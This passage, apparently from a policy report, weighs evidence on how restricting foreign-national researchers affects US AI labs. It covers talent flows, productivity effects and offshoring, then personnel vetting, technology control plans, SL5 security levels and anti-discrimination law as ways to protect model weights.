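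Flynn and colleagues inferred ethnicity from names, and their data cover only people who posted a CV on the academic site ORCID. They studied PhD places, which pay a modest stipend, and someone with a $275,000 offer from a lab has a stronger reason to put up with hostility. But labs recruit from American PhD programmes, so a student who went to Toronto or London in 2019 may be a candidate they are missing now.

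AI researchers who took their first degrees in China have become much more likely to work there. In 2019, 56 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were at US institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. By 2025, 69 percent were working in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, drawing on data in The Economist, gives almost the same figure and says the share has more than doubled since 2019. Measured from Sheehan and Zhuang's 37 percent, it has slightly less than doubled.

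American policy probably explains only part of this rise. Chinese companies and universities improved greatly over the same six years, so ambitious graduates had less need to go abroad. None of these counts has a comparison group that would show how much each cause contributed.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a summary by the university's AI institute, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has dropped 89 percent since 2017. The chart beside the claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), so a rise in departures could account for some of the drop.

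Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the net inflow of talent to the US at 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean the US gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 310 in 2025. The underlying data cover only talent outside China, so they are weak evidence about moves between the US and China. Canada and Germany had net losses in 2025, and Britain gained only about five people a month. The researchers who stopped coming to the US therefore don't seem to have gone to other rich countries in large numbers, and many may have stayed at home.

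### People who leave

Moser and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the Eastern and Southern European scientists already in the US stayed after the 1920s quotas took effect.

Departures of Chinese-born scientists rose after the Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports a 75 percent increase, with two-thirds of those who moved going to China. But departures had been growing for years, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to Asia Times. If the 75 percent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. Had departures kept growing at the rate of the previous eight years, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The actual number would be roughly 800 above that trend, and the pandemic or China's growing research budgets could explain some of the difference.

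*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists' affiliations across 2.3 million papers and found a similar pattern. By 2018, junior scientists were already returning to China at four to five times the rate of 2005 to 2010, and by 2021 the rate was five to six times as high in most fields. The study compares these rates with earlier years instead of with an unaffected group, so it can't isolate the effect of the initiative. The returnees were also a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the US.

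Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. The team warns that its sample probably exaggerates the harm, because it could not draw the sample at random. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also stay.

Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving back to China grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. That count includes people returning from any country, so it overstates American losses.

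The best evidence for AI in particular comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who traced 100 China-educated researchers from 2019. By 2025, after a period that included the China Initiative, long visa delays and the pandemic, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. CSET found a similar rate for an earlier group, with nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished US doctorates in AI through 2018 staying for at least five years.

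A low departure rate can still mean a serious loss of talent, because the loss depends on who leaves. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including the one that Anthropic says could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Sheehan and Zhuang don't say that American restrictions caused Yang to leave, and a founder may want to go home for many reasons.

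### What DeepSeek's authors reveal

Some people cite DeepSeek as evidence that the US trains researchers and then loses them. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved internationally, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Hoover concludes that the US has a problem keeping the people it trains.

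The second figure can't support that conclusion because Hoover started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. A Chinese-born researcher who stayed at Google would almost never appear in that data. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and followed them forward, which is the right way to estimate how many stay.

The 53.5 percent figure is more useful. If so many of DeepSeek's researchers never needed an American visa, keeping Chinese nationals out of US labs would do little to hold back such a company. Time in America may still have helped. The 80 authors with any US affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* reports that in the first version of the study, which covered fewer papers, 63 percent of the authors with US ties had spent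 just one year in the US.

Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, takes the opposite view from Hoover. He argues that America has shown an exceptional "capture effect", attracting and benefiting from strong Chinese researchers, and that shutting them out hurts the US more than China. The high stay rates support his claim about the past, but they are weaker evidence about the future because they describe people who chose America when China had far fewer frontier jobs.

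### Scientists who stay but produce less

A restriction can also reduce the output of people who never move. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's output fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent.

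The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic, so COVID-19 probably doesn't explain all of it. Asian scientists lost more than others in the same group. In interviews, scientists blamed lost NIH money, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start joint projects. A private lab doesn't depend on NIH grants, and its staff mostly work with one another, so they don't need permission to work with Chinese universities. The 10 percent figure is therefore probably too high for a lab whose foreign staff can still do their jobs.

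Flynn and colleagues found a smaller effect across science and engineering. After 2016, ethnically Chinese scientists in the US published 2 to 6 percent less than similar colleagues of other backgrounds, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7 percent.

Research in China suffered too, which supporters of restrictions might count as a success. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the China Initiative cut yearly citations by 6 percent for researchers in China who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of papers from Chinese scientists who relied on American work. Both results could be right if those scientists kept publishing as much but their papers had less influence.

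Losses appear to have been much larger after the immigration quotas of the 1920s. Moser and colleagues identified research fields in which Eastern and Southern European scientists had been prominent before the quotas. After 1924, patenting by US scientists in those fields fell 30 percent relative to other fields. Patenting by American-born scientists fell by about as much, even though the quotas didn't apply to them.

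Moser and colleagues think the Americans suffered because they had fewer foreign colleagues to learn from. They give the example of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian-born mathematician who was refused a US re-entry visa in 1954. Americans made up 60 percent of his new co-authors before then, but only 24 percent from then until he could return in 1963.

Still, the size of this spillover is hard to believe. The 568 missing physical scientists would have produced about 1,331 patents themselves, or 2.3 each. The total shortfall was 21,674 patents, which implies that other people produced about 36 fewer patents for each missing scientist. The affected fields may have been declining for some other reason. Patents in the same fields did not fall in Canada, which had no such quotas. This is evidence against a worldwide decline, but it doesn't rule out a cause specific to the US, such as American companies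 moving their research money elsewhere.

### Evidence that others fill the gap

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30 percent of them to the US, according to the NBER's summary of the research (2012). Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compares American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' to those working in other areas. The first group became less productive. Its members were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and they wrote fewer outstanding papers. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but total output did not grow greatly.

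If that result applied in reverse, barring foreign researchers would help American ones and do little harm to the field. The result fits mathematics well because universities have a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages. Frontier labs have been adding jobs very quickly, so a foreign hire is less likely to take an American's place. But their computing power is limited, so the remaining researchers would each have more of it, which would soften the loss.

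The effects of losing a researcher also aren't simply the reverse of the effects of gaining one. American mathematicians could keep learning from the Soviets' papers no matter how crowded their field became, but a lab that suddenly loses the person running an experiment may have to stop it.

The H-1B lottery provides a cleaner test, because chance decides which companies get a worker. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) compared companies that won the lottery with companies that lost. They found that each additional visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the winning company and had no significant effect on innovation. They also found that companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster because they differ in other ways, so their growth is weak evidence that the visas help.

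This study is the strongest evidence that an ordinary employer can manage without one more H-1B worker, but it is less informative about AI labs. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2015), an earlier draft, used the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007. Those lotteries covered only petitions that arrived on the last day before the government reached the cap, so the results reflect late applicants filling typical H-1B jobs. The workers crowded out by H-1B hires may have included other foreigners as well as Americans.

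Economists who matched the larger 2007 lottery to Census Bureau employment records got a different result. Winning companies hired more college-educated immigrants and grew, with no net displacement of college-educated Americans. Small, highly productive companies that depend on skilled staff benefited more. AI labs are no longer small, but otherwise they resemble these companies more than they resemble the average H-1B employer.

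### Work that moves abroad

Companies that can't bring a worker to the United States can sometimes employ the same person elsewhere. In 2004 the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Multinationals that depended heavily on skilled foreign workers then increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more than those that depended on them less, according to Britta Glennon's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (NBER, 2020). Canada, India and China gained the most jobs.

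The comparison with other multinationals accounts for the general growth of business abroad. But many companies that relied on H-1Bs were technology companies, which may have had other reasons to expand in India then. The figure also doesn't mean that 27 percent of the missing jobs went abroad.

Glennon's result applies well to visa limits. If a lab can't get a British engineer an H-1B, it can employ her in its London office, where she can do much the same work.

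A foreign-person rule is different because a foreign researcher would need a licence in London too, and a foreign competitor could hire her instead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that when researchers leave for China, she would worry about their tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful.

### Who is competing for them?

China offers returning researchers competitive salaries, research funding, good facilities and relocation packages, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*. The Chinese government has recruited scientists from abroad through national programmes since 2008, and in October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science graduates come without an employer's sponsorship. Times Higher Education counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who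 left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026.

Lee says Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as those at big Chinese technology companies, although the gap is narrowing. She adds that some Chinese staff in the US feel they can rise only so far, and that returnees face bureaucracy and political constraints. The pay gap would matter less to a researcher whom the US had barred from the newest models, because they could do frontier work in China but not in the US.

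China also restricts travel by its own AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions stop some people from reaching American labs. They may also help the US keep the Chinese researchers it already has, because a researcher who takes a sensitive job in China can't be sure they'll be able to leave again. There seem to be no public figures on either effect.

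Britain, Canada and the European Union have all set aside money to attract researchers, mostly academics. In 2025 the EU announced €500 million over three years, and Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 people. Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund aims to bring in 60 to 80 researchers over five years. That is at most £180,000 per person per year, which has to cover both salary and research. Few people at a frontier lab would move for such an offer, though some who wanted to return to academic work might.

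Work permits probably matter more to foreign staff than government grants do. In July 2023 Canada offered open permits to people who held American H-1Bs, and it reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. Applying is an easy precaution, so this is better evidence of anxiety among H-1B workers than of plans to move. Google DeepMind's London headquarters and the labs' other foreign offices attract staff more than any government grant does, as long as no US rule restricts work there.

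### The effects on one lab

The hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers employs 300 foreign persons and hires another 120 a year. Suppose a new rule frightens them but lets nearly all of them continue their work, as the China Initiative did for most scientists.

| Effect | Borrowed rate | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Extra departures from the US | 13 in 100 leave over six years, and the rule raises this by 75% | About 5 people a year |
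| Missing recruits | 15% fewer foreign hires | 18 people a year |
| Lower output among those who stay | 2% to 6% | The work of 6 to 18 people |

After five years, about 25 people would have left the lab and about 90 others would never have come. The lab could replace some of them with Americans, though perhaps not equally strong ones. The rates used for these estimates come mostly from universities and could be too high or too low. High pay should make lab researchers more willing to stay, but they also get more offers from abroad than a typical scientist does.

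These numbers are a reasonable starting point for a narrow rule on weights and the most dangerous evaluations, which would directly restrict only 15 of the 300. But they are much too low for a rule that barred all 300 from the newest model. People born in India or China might stay to protect a green card case that had already taken years, while a Canadian with an offer in Toronto would have less to lose. Perhaps a fifth of the 300 would quit within a year, but this is a guess, and no past restriction is similar enough to test it.

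Where affected staff went would depend on how many companies the rule covered. If it applied to one lab, most would probably join another American lab, and the United States would lose little. If it applied to every American lab, anyone who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have to find a foreign employer.

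## Can labs protect their models without excluding foreign staff?

A lab can protect its model weights fairly well without excluding foreign staff, by giving very few people access to them and vetting those people closely, whatever their nationality. This works less well for training methods, which many more people need to know. These controls also can't replace an export licence where the law requires one, and discrimination and privacy laws limit the checks a lab can make.

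### Six parts of a technology control plan

Employers in other industries use a technology control plan (TCP) to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require one with every deemed-export application. In it, the employer has to explain how it will keep the technology from foreign persons who aren't authorised to receive it.

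Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for, and *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, a guide for research institutions, gives the same six. In a lab they might work like this:

- **Management commitment:** senior people put their names to the plan, and someone has the power to refuse access even if that delays a launch.
- **Physical security:** the lab controls who can enter rooms where they could see or overhear controlled work.
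- **Information security:** the lab limits accounts, protects stored files and keeps logs.
- **Personnel screening:** someone checks employees before they get access.
- **Training:** engineers learn that posting a screenshot can be an export.
- **Self-evaluation:** auditors look for gaps, such as an agent that still reaches a restricted model for someone who lost access last month.

If a lab logged the prompts and answers of its internal models, as Just Security recommends, and 1,000 researchers each sent 200 prompts a day, it would collect 200,000 exchanges daily. Software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give reviewers 200 false alarms a day. The logs would probably be more useful for investigating a suspected leak than for stopping one.

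A technology control plan (TCP) still takes nationality into account. The University of Pittsburgh's full plans record the nationality of everyone on a project because licence requirements depend on it. But a plan can restrict a person's access to controlled material without affecting the rest of their job.

A TCP would not have exempted Anthropic from the June 2026 directive, but it might have shortened the talks. If a lab already knows which employees are foreign persons and what each can access, it can offer BIS specific conditions on the first day.

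### Which jobs need which checks?

In July 2026 Just Security proposed scaling checks on staff to the harm each person could do. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search for their names on restricted-party lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also be reviewed for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.

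The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking them after they started the job. The lab would weigh factors such as foreign influence and money troubles.

The middle group could become very large. If 700 of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers used an unreleased model for everyday coding, the lab would have to review the foreign contacts of all 700. It could instead give most of them a version with safeguards on and review only those who use the model without safeguards.

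*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter checks. It is a draft for the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together lab security engineers, government specialists and data centre companies. SL5 means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. Such an operation might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion.

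The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. The obligations build up from one level to the next.

| Level | Background check | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, two-person approval of critical operations |
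| 5 | Interviews as at level 4 | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Even staff at level 1 would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Under Just Security's proposal, a recruiter or lawyer with no access to models would need only the status and list checks. That seems more sensible for ordinary staff, because detailed files on every employee would themselves be a target for foreign intelligence services.

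Some SL5 protections don't depend on judging anyone's loyalty. The lab would bar anyone from being alone in the most secure rooms and would physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 93 days. A 10-megabyte file describing how the lab trained the model would take 80 seconds, so the limit does almost nothing to protect training methods.

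The March 2026 draft of SL5 is version 0.1, and the task force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how a lab should screen non-US citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard. This is the hardest part of using the system instead of excluding foreign staff, because a lab can't easily check twenty years of addresses and jobs in a country whose government won't cooperate.

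### Whom discrimination law protects

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Employers may restrict a job by citizenship or immigration status if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. The export rules alone don't require such a restriction, because they limit what an employer can share with a worker but contain no hiring requirements.

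The INA's ban on citizenship discrimination protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum, and green card holders who haven't missed the time limit for applying for citizenship. It doesn't protect people on H-1B, O-1 or student visas. Export law's definition of "foreign person" excludes largely the same people the ban protects.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects visa holders from discrimination by national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that refusing to hire non-citizens isn't automatically national-origin discrimination. Refusing to hire someone because they come from China is much more likely to count as discrimination of this kind. Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a lab can't invoke it just by deciding that its work is sensitive.

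A lab may have more legal room to turn away a Canadian on an O-1 visa than a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai, which is a poor match for the security risk. Asking everyone about foreign ties avoids singling out one group. Applicants could still sue if the questions screened out far more people of one national origin and the lab couldn't show that the job required those questions.

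Some employers have broken these rules by interpreting export law too broadly. The National Law Review reports that General Motors combined its export check with its check of whether new hires could legally work in the US. Under a 2023 settlement, it had to separate the two and stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports. The Justice Department advises employers to ask about status for export purposes only when the job involves controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to keep the documents separate from work-permission forms.

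In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX had routinely discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire or consider them. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said that export laws impose "strict limitations on who it can employ", according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk’s SpaceX*. Musk complained that the company couldn't even hire Canadians, but that didn't answer the allegation, because export law treats a Canadian on a visa, but not a refugee, as a foreign person.

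SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the administrative judges who hear such cases, and a federal court in Texas paused the proceedings. In February 2025 the Justice Department dropped the case permanently, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, and Musk was working for the administration at the time, so a lab would be unwise to treat the outcome as permission to do what SpaceX allegedly did.

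### California's right to see the report

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report.

The copy is a problem for counterintelligence because a foreign agent could learn from it what investigators have noticed. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, says the law in effect prevents companies from making such assessments. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organisation that helps companies and universities counter economic espionage.

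ICRAA probably doesn't prevent background checks. It doesn't forbid them, and a lab could have its own security staff do the most sensitive part, although the law also gives people some rights over public records that an employer collects itself. The right to a copy of the report is also useful because it lets candidates correct mistakes. Many Chinese names look identical in English spelling, so an investigator could easily attribute one engineer's military research to another.

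Lyons wants Congress to override the state law so that technology companies can check employees for foreign influence. Just Security suggests a narrower override, which would suspend only the procedural requirements that cause problems, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Recruiters and salespeople, for example, would keep their rights. But if Congress removed the right to a copy, it would need to give candidates another way to challenge errors.

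### Government help with vetting

US agencies have information that a lab can't buy, such as intelligence about whom foreign services are trying to recruit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with AI companies. Companies can choose whether to take part, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

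The partnerships "may" include help with personnel vetting, so the agencies could have met the October 3 deadline by sharing threat reports, without helping to vet anyone. It is unclear whether any lab had received vetting help by December 2026. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish anything about the partnerships, so the partnerships could have begun without any public announcement.

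Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation about a person's access, which would reduce the friction with California law. Foreign staff generally can't get an ordinary security clearance. According to RAND, agencies already assess people for "public trust" positions, which carry responsibility but don't require access to classified information. These assessments are for the government's own positions, so extending them to private labs would require new arrangements.

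The Energy Department's national laboratories offer the closest working example. Paul Doucette of Battelle, which has a role in eight of those laboratories, says in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) that the department extensively screens everyone who enters them or uses their networks. He says it rejects about 10 percent of access requests from foreign nationals. At that rate, the hypothetical lab with 300 foreign persons would refuse access to 30 and keep the other 270.

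The comparison is rough because the department's figure covers requests to enter its sites, not just job applications. A rejection rate also doesn't measure how many spies got through. But the laboratories handle secrets as sensitive as a frontier lab's and still admit most of the foreigners who request access. Both chambers' defence bills for fiscal 2025, however, contained provisions to bar certain foreign nationals from the laboratories.

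### What the labs disclose

Labs have published little about how they vet staff. On April 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked how the companies screen people with access to weights, how many Chinese nationals they employ and which jobs, if any, are closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators asked for answers by May 26, but the companies don't appear to have published any.

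A company asked which jobs it closes to Chinese nationals may be admitting to discrimination if it names any that the law doesn't require it to close, but it invites an attack from Congress if it names none. A list of roles that need close vetting, with the same checks for everyone, would be easier to defend.

Labs have said more about protecting their computer systems. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to its model weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Under its safety policy at the time, that level of security was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a foreign state.

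The SL5 draft lists Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief among its contributors. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being named doesn't mean endorsing everything in the draft, and it doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

### Where graded access could fail

Vetting doesn't catch every spy, as the cases of Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen show. A background check on Linwei Ding when Google hired him might have found little of concern except his nationality, because he started uploading files only about three years later. His year of uploads could also have fallen between two of the checks in the SL5 draft, which are 13 months apart. Monitoring large uploads and banning undisclosed second jobs would have been more likely to catch him.

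Keeping the access list short removes most of the insider risk to model weights, even before any vetting, as in the earlier base-rate example. A spy whom vetting misses is then less likely to be able to steal them. Nobody seems to have found an equally good way to protect training methods. A lab can divide the knowledge between teams, but researchers work more slowly when they can't discuss each other's results.

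A review of foreign contacts could in practice become a nationality test. A Chinese engineer who flies home every winter and calls her parents every week has both regular foreign travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as do most of her Chinese colleagues. A reviewer who would be blamed for approving a spy, but not for refusing an honest engineer, will be tempted to refuse them all.

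Labs can best avoid excluding staff by nationality if they treat a foreign contact as a reason to ask questions, and refuse access only for something more specific, such as undisclosed payments or a relative whom officials have already threatened. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told the National Academies' workshop that research security policies should avoid racial profiling and have clear mechanisms for due process. A lab could give reasons for each refusal and allow an appeal to someone outside the security team. It could also compare approval rates by nationality. If it approved 95 percent of British applicants and 40 percent of Chinese ones, it would need to find out why.

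Secret government recommendations would make an appeal much harder. If a lab turns down an engineer on government advice, the engineer may never learn whether the advice was based on a real intelligence report or a mix-up with someone of the same name. The government could let an independent reviewer with a security clearance see the evidence, though this would take time and wouldn't satisfy everyone.

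Handing staff files to the government also creates a risk that they will be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on more than 21 million people, a theft widely attributed to China. Such files list relatives abroad, debts and past mistakes, which a foreign intelligence service can use to decide whom to pressure. A lab's own files on its staff carry the same risk, and a lab may be easier to hack than the government.

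Officials could also use vetting information for immigration enforcement. Anthropic has warned investors that the government might target its staff's visas, and a vetting partnership could give the government a detailed list of those staff and their families. The deemed-export process already requires details of a foreign employee's passport, visa, place of birth, education, job history and military service. Congress could bar immigration authorities from using vetting files, but foreign staff might still hesitate to trust a government that is in dispute with their employer.

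Chinese nationals would remain the hardest cases, because even perfect vetting doesn't remove a licence requirement or change the State Department's policy of refusing them access to weapons data. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its policy is to approve deemed-export applications if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. But the approval lasts only while the employee has a valid visa and work authorisation, so a delayed renewal could end it. Under any of these proposals, some Chinese researchers would have to give up part of their work, though far fewer than under a ban on foreign persons.

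### Wider immigration with tighter security

Some advocates want labs to become much more secure and to recruit more people from abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has urged the Pentagon to identify and recruit leading AI researchers, including people at Chinese labs who would be useful for defence. It has also published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, with personnel security as one part. Lyons calls America's ability to attract global talent, including Chinese talent, one of its most decisive advantages.

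Labs can protect their models without excluding foreign staff as long as hiring someone doesn't automatically give them access to the weights. A lab with 50 people on its access list can recruit another 100 researchers from China without adding anyone to the list. Hiring them also leaves fewer researchers for Chinese competitors. Sceptics can reply that a larger Chinese workforce gives China's intelligence services more people to approach, and that many of these employees would still learn valuable training methods. How much the risk grows depends partly on whether those services are short of targets or short of officers to recruit them, and there is no public evidence to settle that question.

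Tighter security could also make it easier for foreign staff to ask for help. Lyons proposes that a Chinese researcher under pressure from Beijing be able to report it and receive protection, and that people who expose espionage networks be eligible for immigration benefits. Today, an engineer on an H-1B who reports that her parents have been threatened might lose her access, then her job, then her right to live in the country. If she expects that, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the lab loses a chance to prevent a theft.

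More green cards would remove much of the legal problem, but foreign governments could still put pressure on staff members' relatives abroad. A lab would then have to rely on its own checks of roles and people. Smith said both parties see the need for an immigration route for highly skilled scientists and engineers, but that he doesn't expect Congress to create one until it reforms immigration as a whole. Labs can shorten their access lists without waiting for Congress.
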